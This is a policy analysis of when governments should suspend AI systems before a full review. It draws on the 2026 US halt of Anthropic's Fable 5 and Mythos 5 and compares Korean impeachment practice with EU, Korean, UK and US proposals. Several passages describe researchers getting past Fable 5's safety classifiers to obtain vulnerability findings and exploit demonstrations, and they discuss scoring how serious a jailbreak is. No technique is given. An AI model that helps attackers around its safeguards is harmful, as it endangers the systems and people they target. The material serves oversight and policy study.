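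### Anthropic's account and its tests

Anthropic did not deny that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but it considered the result minor. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of advanced models would stop. After the order, it tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

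Suspending Fable 5 does little to stop attackers if they can get the same help from models that remain available, so the tests are the best evidence that the order was an overreaction. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the government may have feared that a more determined attacker could get much further with a similar method. Anthropic answered that the bypass had reached only the outer zone of its safeguards, where the classifiers block low-risk work as a precaution, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

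Most of the evidence supporting Anthropic comes from the company itself. In its first statement, on the day of the order, Anthropic described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code included in its later account. One outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's report, which the company had shared with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion and that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from any AI model.

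Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, though, and CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic's account. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case on how serious the bypass was, but the government has published almost none of its own.

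### How the suspension ended

The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, joined talks on Monday, June 15, that ended without an agreement. The two sides kept negotiating afterward, in talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily.

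On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place, but *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

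Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5 stayed offline because it was for the general public. The Korean Constitutional Court has no such intermediate option. Returning an AI system to vetted users first can reduce the damage of a suspension while an investigation continues, provided the vetting is fair to customers who are not on the list. Many of Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 after the controls had ended.

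On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. It stops that technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a whole system must also weigh preventing harm against blocking harmless use, but each classifier error affects only one request, and the developer can adjust the classifier without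 shutting anything down.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well. It will:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release;
- quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
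- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. But the Commerce Department tied the end of the suspension to Anthropic's future conduct. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter also covered future models.

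Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers can show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate. Since June, a developer that declines to take part has to consider the possibility of a suspension, which makes the system only weakly voluntary.

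Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple. An agreed scale could help a regulator judge how serious a jailbreak is, as the grave violation test helps a court judge how serious a president's violations are, but so far it is a proposal from the companies that the regulator would be judging.

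The settlement is weak evidence about who was right. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered those plans. That gave it good reason to accept a new classifier even if it considered the old one adequate. Rozenshtein argues that the government also wanted to end the ban quickly, because a long one could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Each side could then claim that the outcome fit its account. Sacks had said that the restriction would end once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and Anthropic could point to the weaker models and say that there had been little to fix.

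### Comparison with Roh's suspension

Roh had made the remarks the Assembly accused him of making, and Fable 5 had produced the output in Amazon's report. In both cases the dispute was mainly about how serious this was, and the suspension began before anyone independent had considered that question. Roh returned to office after 63 days. Approved users regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the public regained access to Fable 5 after 19 days.

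The Constitutional Court ended Roh's suspension by ruling on the charges. In the American case, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension, evaluated the risk, negotiated the terms of return and decided when they were good enough. CAISI contributed technical expertise, but it is part of the same department, so it could not serve as a reviewing tribunal. No court or other independent body decided whether the order was justified. Without such a ruling, no one can say with confidence that the suspension was a mistake, although the published evidence suggests it was. Anyone counting how often authorities wrongly suspend AI systems would have to leave this case out or judge it themselves.

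Negotiation was probably faster than a full trial would have been, but it gave other developers less guidance. The Korean ruling established that the neutrality rule applied to presidents and roughly how serious a breach had to be to justify removal from office. Lutnick did not specify in his letters how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspending a model. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

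Roh also regained all his powers without having to promise anything, whereas Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, and its developer had accepted new obligations to the department that had suspended the model. The filter may have been a worthwhile improvement, but it now blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, and no independent body has weighed that drawback against the danger the filter removes.

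## The case for suspending at once and reviewing afterwards

The June 2026 order lacked an independent review, but a regulator could add one and act just as quickly. People who favor suspending first must think that a mistaken halt is easier to put right than the harm a halt might prevent, but they don't have to think that most accusations are true.

### Harm that no later ruling can undo

The South Korean rule was most useful in the case of Yoon Suk Yeol. On the night of December 3, 2024, he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted within hours to end it. Yoon backed down but remained president and commander of the armed forces. On December 6 Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, called for a prompt suspension, saying Yoon might otherwise do something equally extreme. The Assembly suspended Yoon eight days later. Under the American rule, he would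 have commanded the army until the Court ruled the following April.

Han was worried about what Yoon might do next, and others could share that worry before the Court ruled on martial law. A regulator facing a dangerous AI system is in a similar position. If it suspends a hosted model and a tribunal later clears it, the developer can switch the model back on, and users will have lost some weeks of service. But a ruling can't bring back patients who died or make stolen records secret again if the model was helping attackers break into hospitals.

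The regulator also knows least on the day of the accusation. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when better information is coming, it can be right to put off an irreversible choice even if that choice looks slightly better on present evidence. This supports a short suspension during an investigation that is likely to settle the question, but gives much less support to a long one that produces no new information.

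European judges have accepted similar reasoning about food. In March 1996, days after the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease, the European Commission banned exports of British beef. Britain sued, and in 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before it is fully clear whether a health risk is real and how serious it is. In 2002, in a case Pfizer brought over an antibiotic in animal feed, a lower EU court added that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify such action.

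The argument is weaker when halting one system would not prevent the harm, as Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggested about Fable 5. A suspension can also do permanent damage. South Koreans elected a new Assembly while Roh was suspended, and that election could not be rerun when he was reinstated a month later.

### What the accused can do during an inquiry

A president who keeps full powers can use them to pressure the officials investigating the case. Suspension removes those powers, though not all of the president's influence. In January 2025, nearly three weeks after Yoon's suspension began, the presidential security service stopped investigators from detaining him.

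The risk of losing evidence is a poor reason to suspend an AI system, unless the system can itself alter the evidence, as an AI agent with broad access to a company's computers might. The developer holds most of the evidence, including records of what users asked, internal test results and the exact version that was running. It may lose some of this innocently, since companies update models often and delete old records on a schedule. But switching the model off doesn't protect the evidence, because the developer still holds it. The regulator needs to order the developer to keep it, and can do so while the model stays online.

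Speed is a better reason to suspend first, because an AI system can help thousands of attackers at the same time, while even a hurried hearing takes days. Roh's case depended on public statements, and it still took the Korean Court two months. No tribunal could have held a full hearing in the hours between Amazon's call and the US order, although a judge on call might have made a provisional decision.

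A halt also gives the developer a reason to want the inquiry to end. While its model is running, the developer earns money every day that the inquiry continues and has little reason to hurry. Anthropic left its models running until the order arrived, then reached a settlement with the government in less than three weeks. But a halt creates this pressure whether or not the accusation is sound, and a developer that is losing customers may accept conditions that a tribunal would never have imposed.

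### Accusations made to obtain a suspension

If an accusation is enough to suspend someone, anyone who wants the suspension has a reason to accuse, as Roh's opponents did. With AI, a competitor could report a rival's model in the week of its launch, or a minister could use a suspension to punish a company that had refused a government contract. The accuser gets much of the benefit as soon as the suspension begins, even if the tribunal later rejects the case.

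Defenders of immediate suspension can reply that a high voting threshold makes such accusations hard to use. When the Assembly suspended Park in 2016 and Yoon in 2024, the opposition had fewer than the required 200 seats and needed votes from the president's own party. But the threshold did not protect Roh, who had too few allies, and it does not apply to most other officials. The Assembly impeached several of them from 2023 onward, and the Court reinstated most of those whose cases it decided.

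The threshold also delayed Yoon's suspension, which is the easiest to defend. On December 7, 2024, most members of his party walked out before the first impeachment vote. Only 195 members voted, too few for the motion to pass, and Yoon kept his full powers for another week.

A regulator needs no comparable vote to suspend an AI system, so the main limit would have to be a narrow trigger, meaning a strict rule about what an official must know or believe before ordering a suspension. The EU, South Korea and Britain have adopted or proposed very different triggers.

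### The EU: an evaluation before a ban

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Under Article 79, which covers systems, a national market surveillance authority (an agency that polices unsafe products) must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

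Suspicion therefore leads only to an evaluation. The ban can come before the EU's final decision, but only after the national authority has found a breach, which is a much stricter requirement than an accusation.

It is also slow. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, which the AI Act adopts, an authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing an order. Together with the 15 days for compliance, that can add five weeks to the evaluation, longer than the whole suspension of Fable 5. In urgent cases the authority may issue the order first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. This exception follows the logic of suspending first and reviewing afterwards, although the authority reviews its own decision and must already have found a breach.

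Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is a more severe step, though the general EU principle that measures must be proportionate would presumably limit its use.

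The Commission can make a request under Article 93 without first establishing a breach, but the model may keep running if the provider refuses. The Commission can then fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. It left the wording of Articles 79 and 93 unchanged, and both have applied since August 2, 2026. However, it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until December 2027 a national authority can evaluate a hiring tool under Article 79, but this power is of limited use because it depends on finding a breach, and little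 beyond the Act's banned practices and transparency rules applies to the tool yet.

The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole charge of some of the most widely used systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The leading chatbots fit this description. The office has all the powers national authorities have under the Act's enforcement section, presumably including the provisional measures in Article 79. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

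The AI Office needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open an investigation. It can inspect premises and order a company to keep its data. It can also make a company's commitments binding, or impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that defies an order. These powers weaken two of the arguments for an immediate halt, because they can preserve evidence and encourage cooperation while the system stays online, but they don't prevent the system from causing irreversible harm in the meantime.

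European data protection law has led to a faster halt. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for.

### South Korea: stricter about stopping AI than presidents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under Article 40, the science minister may investigate an AI company after discovering or suspecting certain breaches of the Act, or after receiving a complaint. The minister may order the company to stop or correct a breach only after the investigation confirms it, whereas South Korea suspends its president on an accusation.

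The order applies to the breach and not necessarily to the whole system. A company that failed to label AI-generated video, for instance, could comply by adding the label. A company that could not make its system comply in any other way might have to switch it off. But the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large developer could treat as a minor expense, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

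South Korea's privacy regulator has used persuasion to get something closer to a hold. In February 2025, on the regulator's recommendation, the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped offering new downloads of its chatbot app there while the regulator examined how the app handled personal data. Downloads resumed in late April. The pause protected potential new users while letting people who already had the app keep using it.

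### Britain: a proposed power of last resort

British politicians have proposed a measure much closer to immediate suspension, as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules protecting the computer systems behind essential services. The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

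The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the shutdown power in the Commons, with eleven co-sponsors from several parties. The campaign group that worked with Sobel on it describes it in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The clause would allow regulations empowering the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out the trigger. The minister must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that:

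- a relevant computer system has suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would need only reasonable grounds, not a finding, and so could act before any investigation was complete. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. A data center could reopen only after its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Unlike Roh, the operator would have to meet these conditions even if the minister had been wrong.

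The clause also allows the High Court to cancel measures and award compensation, but only when the government acts against an operator it suspects of breaking the shutdown rules. It does not provide for a court to review the original shutdown order. Companies could presumably still use the ordinary procedure for challenging ministers' decisions.

This trigger would exclude many weak accusations. It would probably have ruled out shutting down Fable 5 on the public evidence, because Amazon's researchers had shown what the model could help an attacker do, not that anyone had used it to compromise a system. But waiting for a compromise may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise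 our critical national infrastructure". That aim calls for an earlier trigger than the one in Sobel's clause, which would mean letting in more mistaken accusations.

Sobel's clause would require data centers to install the equipment they need to obey a shutdown order, and to practice using it. That equipment could become a target. In the Commons debate of June 16, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Another, Chi Onwurah, cited the US order against Fable 5, issued four days earlier, as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services.

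The British government rejected the shutdown proposals in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available abroad or someone developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong if the danger is an attacker overseas, but weaker if the danger comes from a system that British hospitals or power companies are using, because switching it off in Britain would stop it from damaging them.

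The government has proposed a power that could deal with that second danger, with a much looser trigger than Sobel's. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order certain organizations, including providers of essential services, to stop using a supplier's products. The minister would have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from their use, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI model that a supplier provides as a service, though the amendments don't single out AI. An order would leave the model running for everyone else.

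The minister could issue an order without any incident or any finding that the supplier had broken a rule. The minister would normally have to consult the supplier and the organization, and give the organization reasons, but could skip either step on national security grounds. The minister could also forbid the organization to reveal that the order exists. Parliament would normally have to approve the regulations specifying which organizations could receive orders, but not each order. These rules would leave little to discourage a minister from acting on a weak accusation, and secrecy would make a mistake hard to discover.

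In October the government proposed a further amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticizes what appears to be the same clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection is a milder power than suspension, and it could give a minister better evidence before ordering one. But a government could also misuse it to pressure a particular company.

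## The case for suspending only under set standards and fast independent review

Someone can want the government to have the power to halt an AI system immediately and still object to how the Commerce Department halted Fable 5. Lutnick gave no reasons, applied no published standard and decided himself when to lift the restriction. On this middle view, officials may act before anyone has proved the accusation, but they must apply criteria published in advance and show the developer their evidence. A separate body must then decide within days whether the halt continues.

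### Amodei, Rozenshtein and the Atlantic Council

On June 10, 2026, two days before the government stopped two of Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to stop AI models. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would require outside testing and could block or reverse a release. He would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

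Amodei did not always want binding rules. He thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form they would take, but that the risks are now clear enough to regulate. If he is right about the earlier period, published criteria could go out of date just as quickly.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay, offers lawmakers several limits that they could combine. Under one, the agency could act only if the developer had failed in a specified way or a significant risk of catastrophe had been found. The failures include skipping a required report or evaluation, or using an evaluator who was not independent or had too little access to the model. The finding of risk would have to come from the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluator, not from the agency. Another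 option would make the agency sue for a remedy instead of ordering one. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could get a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The rule against an agency acting on its own assessment would probably have prevented the Commerce Department from restricting Fable 5 based on Amazon's call. The department would have had to wait for the model's evaluator to confirm that the bypass created a catastrophic risk. That would have protected Anthropic from a hasty order, but it would also protect a developer whose evaluator was slow or had missed the danger. Another proposed limit would have helped Anthropic more directly by requiring the department to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. Anthropic could then have argued that its rivals' models did the same things and were still online.

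Rozenshtein found the government's legal authority plausible but called the order "a standardless export letter" resting on disputed technical facts. An official can have the authority to act without a standard for when to use it. Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) describes what such a process might include. The Commerce Department would publish the abilities that trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice developers get, and how they can appeal. CAISI, the department's testing center, would have to make a written finding before BIS could restrict a model. To suspend public access, the government would also need a written finding of "broad,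 ongoing harm," which would go to Congress's commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

These rules would have forced the government to explain itself in June. The 30-day limit would have made less difference, since the public got Fable 5 back after 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm could also prevent the government from acting when the case for speed is strongest, after someone has shown an attack is possible but before anyone has carried it out. A report to Congress is also not a ruling. The Atlantic Council wants developers to be able to appeal, but it doesn't specify who would hear the appeal or how soon.

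### How judges decide before a full hearing

Judges often have to decide whether to grant a temporary order before they know who is right. Granting it may hurt a defendant who later wins, while refusing it may mean that the applicant wins too late to matter. South Korea's Constitutional Court has a test for this choice and applied it in two disputes connected with impeachments, in October 2024 and April 2025.

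Lee Jin-sook, who chaired the broadcasting regulator, brought the earlier case. The Assembly had impeached her in August 2024. Three of the nine justices were due to retire on October 17, and the Constitutional Court Act required at least seven to hear a case. Lee would therefore have stayed suspended, with no trial possible until someone filled the seats. She asked the Court to set the quorum rule aside, and the justices unanimously agreed four days later, according to the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (2024).

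The Court said that it can issue an interim order if:

- the main claim is not clearly inadmissible or groundless;
- the applicant urgently needs protection from harm that would be hard to repair;
- wrongly refusing the order would do more harm than wrongly granting it.

Granting Lee's request would do little harm even if her main claim later failed, because the six remaining justices could examine the evidence and still wait for new colleagues before reaching a verdict. If they refused and her claim later succeeded, she would already have lost her right to a speedy trial, and no ruling could restore the lost time. The Court gave weight to her being unable to use her powers while she waited. It reinstated her in January 2025.

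In the April 2025 case, the Court applied the same reasoning against an official who wanted to use a power. After Yoon's removal, the acting president, Han Duck-soo, named two new justices. A lawyer with a case before the Court objected that an acting president might have no right to appoint them. The Court blocked the appointments a week later, again unanimously, as 한국법률일보 (2025) reported. A delay would do limited harm because seven justices would remain and could wait for the missing two in any case where those two votes could decide the outcome. But if the new justices took their seats and the Court later found their appointment unlawful, every ruling they had joined would be in doubt.

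American judges give more weight to the chance that the applicant will win. In 1986 the appeals judge Richard Posner reduced the choice to a formula. A judge should grant the order if

*P* × *A* > (1 − *P*) × *R*

where *P* is the probability that the applicant will win at trial, *A* is the harm to the applicant if the judge wrongly refuses, and *R* is the harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants. An applicant with a 5 percent chance of winning would have to show that *A* is more than 19 times *R*. Under the Korean test, the same applicant could get the order whenever *A* is larger than *R*, provided that the claim was not clearly groundless.

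The difference is important for AI because the harm a regulator fears may be enormous. If a regulator alleged that a model could help someone start an epidemic, almost no commercial loss would outweigh that harm, and under the Korean test nearly any accusation that wasn't absurd would justify a halt. A tribunal for AI would need something closer to Posner's formula, so that the regulator had to show how likely the harm was as well as how bad. The tribunal would rarely have good numbers, but if it asked for an estimate, the regulator would at least have to distinguish between a demonstrated attack and a theoretical one.

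### Impeachment without the test

The Korean Court weighed the harm on each side before it stopped an acting president from filling two seats, but no one does this before the Assembly suspends an elected president.

A provisional test would probably have led to different results for Roh and Yoon. The charges against Roh were not clearly groundless, so they would have met the first condition. The main danger in leaving him in office was that he might make more partisan remarks before the April election, and a judge could have dealt with that by ordering him not to. Suspending him instead left the country without its elected president for two months. Yoon had sent troops to the parliament, and a judge had no comparably mild way to stop him from doing it again.

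Pyo Myung-hwan, a law professor at Jeju National University, proposed in 2018 that South Korea change the suspension rule. He objected that a hostile majority could paralyze a government without investigating anything, on grounds as broad as any breach of the law. He would make the committee inquiry compulsory, so that a motion would lapse if the Assembly did not send it to the committee. The committee's chair would have to file the case with the Court within a short time of receiving the resolution, such as 72 hours. The Court would also check the Assembly's procedure much more strictly at the outset, because even a flawed vote suspends the president.

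In the end, Pyo wanted South Korea to consider deleting the automatic suspension. He argued that the Assembly should never be able to suspend a president without a court's judgment. He described the German alternative, in which the Federal Constitutional Court may suspend an impeached president by interim order but does not have to. Germany has never impeached a federal president, so no one has seen how the court would use that power. German presidents also have far less power than Korean ones, and the people do not elect them directly.

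The 72-hour limit would not have affected the three presidents, because the Assembly filed each case on the day of the vote. The compulsory inquiry would have delayed Yoon's suspension, which came only 11 days after he declared martial law, unless the committee had worked very fast. Pyo also wanted all nine justices to hear a presidential case and the Court to wait for replacements if any seat was empty. If suspension is automatic, that rule would let politicians prolong it by refusing to fill a seat, so the rule is safe only if a judge can lift the suspension in the meantime.

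### Emergency orders in American aviation

American aviation law already combines an immediate halt with a quick outside check. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and aircraft makers need. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates crashes. Normally the appeal puts the FAA's order on hold, but the order stays in force if the FAA tells the board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect at once.

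The certificate holder then has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review the claim of an emergency. The board must answer within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency that justifies immediate effect, the holder can go back to work during the appeal. The board has 60 days from the FAA's notice to decide the appeal itself, and after that the case can go to a federal appeals court.

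In aviation, the reviewer is independent of the agency that issues the order. The FAA belongs to the Transportation Department, while Congress made the NTSB a separate agency in the 1970s. CAISI and BIS, by contrast, both belong to the Commerce Department.

Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after pilots had complained for years that the FAA was declaring emergencies in cases that were not urgent. For many years afterwards, the board's rules required its judges to assume that the FAA's factual claims were true and to decide only whether those facts amounted to an emergency. That made the review hard to win, and a pilot whom the FAA had falsely accused had to wait for the full appeal. But this kind of review makes sense for catching overreactions, because a judge can decide in five days whether an alleged fault is serious enough to be an emergency without hearing witnesses about whether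 it happened. Roh and Anthropic both needed that kind of review, because they mainly disputed how serious the facts were.

The aviation model is less reassuring for a product that millions of people use. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it used its emergency power over flights rather than the one over certificates. Challenges to that kind of order go straight to a federal appeals court, which has no five-day deadline. The fast review therefore mostly protects individual pilots and operators, whose cases are simpler and whose return to work endangers fewer people if the judge is wrong.

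### Who would review a halt to an AI system

An American developer has little chance of a quick review if the government uses export controls again. The Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick cited in June, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary statute on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue, as Legion did, that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the Act. But it can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable on the evidence, which is the main question an independent reviewer of the Fable 5 order would need to answer.

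*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a procedure much closer to the aviation one. Congress would let certain senior officials issue an emergency order after consulting technical advisers. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need "substantial evidence" of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

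ARI's proposal would make the government go to court, whereas a pilot has to request emergency review. This helps smaller developers. It also helps customers, since a developer that had to request review itself might prefer to settle privately with the regulator, as Anthropic did. However, "substantial evidence" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. In American administrative law, it means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if a judge would have reached a different one. ARI also wants developers to stop further deployment while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. That rule could halt many systems without an emergency order.

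Anthropic has since proposed a narrower power to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

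These thresholds are clear enough for a court to apply, and no regulator could plausibly have stretched them to cover the handful of vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The objection is fair if the government can already use export controls as freely as it did in June. Any published standard would limit that freedom, so supporters have to argue that the government should not have that much. The word "imminent" is harder for them to defend, because an evaluator may discover what a model can do long before anyone can tell when somebody will misuse it.

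On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three other proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a deployment hold with safeguards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement includes a promise of due process but no deadline for a review.

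Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. ARI complained in August that the administration regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria. A mistaken refusal before release does less damage than a mistaken suspension because no customers have built on the model yet. But approval cannot address flaws that people discover later. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found the bypass.

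Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill, which Trahan has since revised, is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. That could make review harder for a court, which would have no general standard for judging a blocked model and would depend on whatever conditions Congress attached to the blocking power.

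A developer would presumably challenge a block under any of the three in the federal courts, which review most agency decisions. If Congress set no special timetable, the developer would have to ask for a temporary order and hope for a quick hearing. Federal judges sometimes grant one within a day, but they can take weeks. The aviation deadlines show that Congress can require a faster answer.

Ireland passed a law in July to enforce the EU's AI Act. Under the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), officers of the market surveillance authorities can issue prohibition notices, and section 77 lets companies appeal certain enforcement measures. The Act has a separate procedure for deciding whether a company has broken the rules and should pay a fine. An independent adjudicator considers the case, and the adjudication takes effect only once the High Court confirms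 it. EU rules require an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it has, but they leave the time limits to each country. The Irish appeals will not cover many of the leading chatbots, because the Commission's AI Office now supervises those.

### Whether a tribunal could be expert and fast enough

Regulators might object that judges know too little about AI to second-guess them and would take too long in an emergency. The objection about time is easier to answer. The Korean Court issued its interim orders in four days and seven days. It did so in October 2024 despite a backlog that a politician put at 1,215 cases. If the halt stays in force until the tribunal rules, delay hurts the developer and its customers but doesn't expose the public to the danger.

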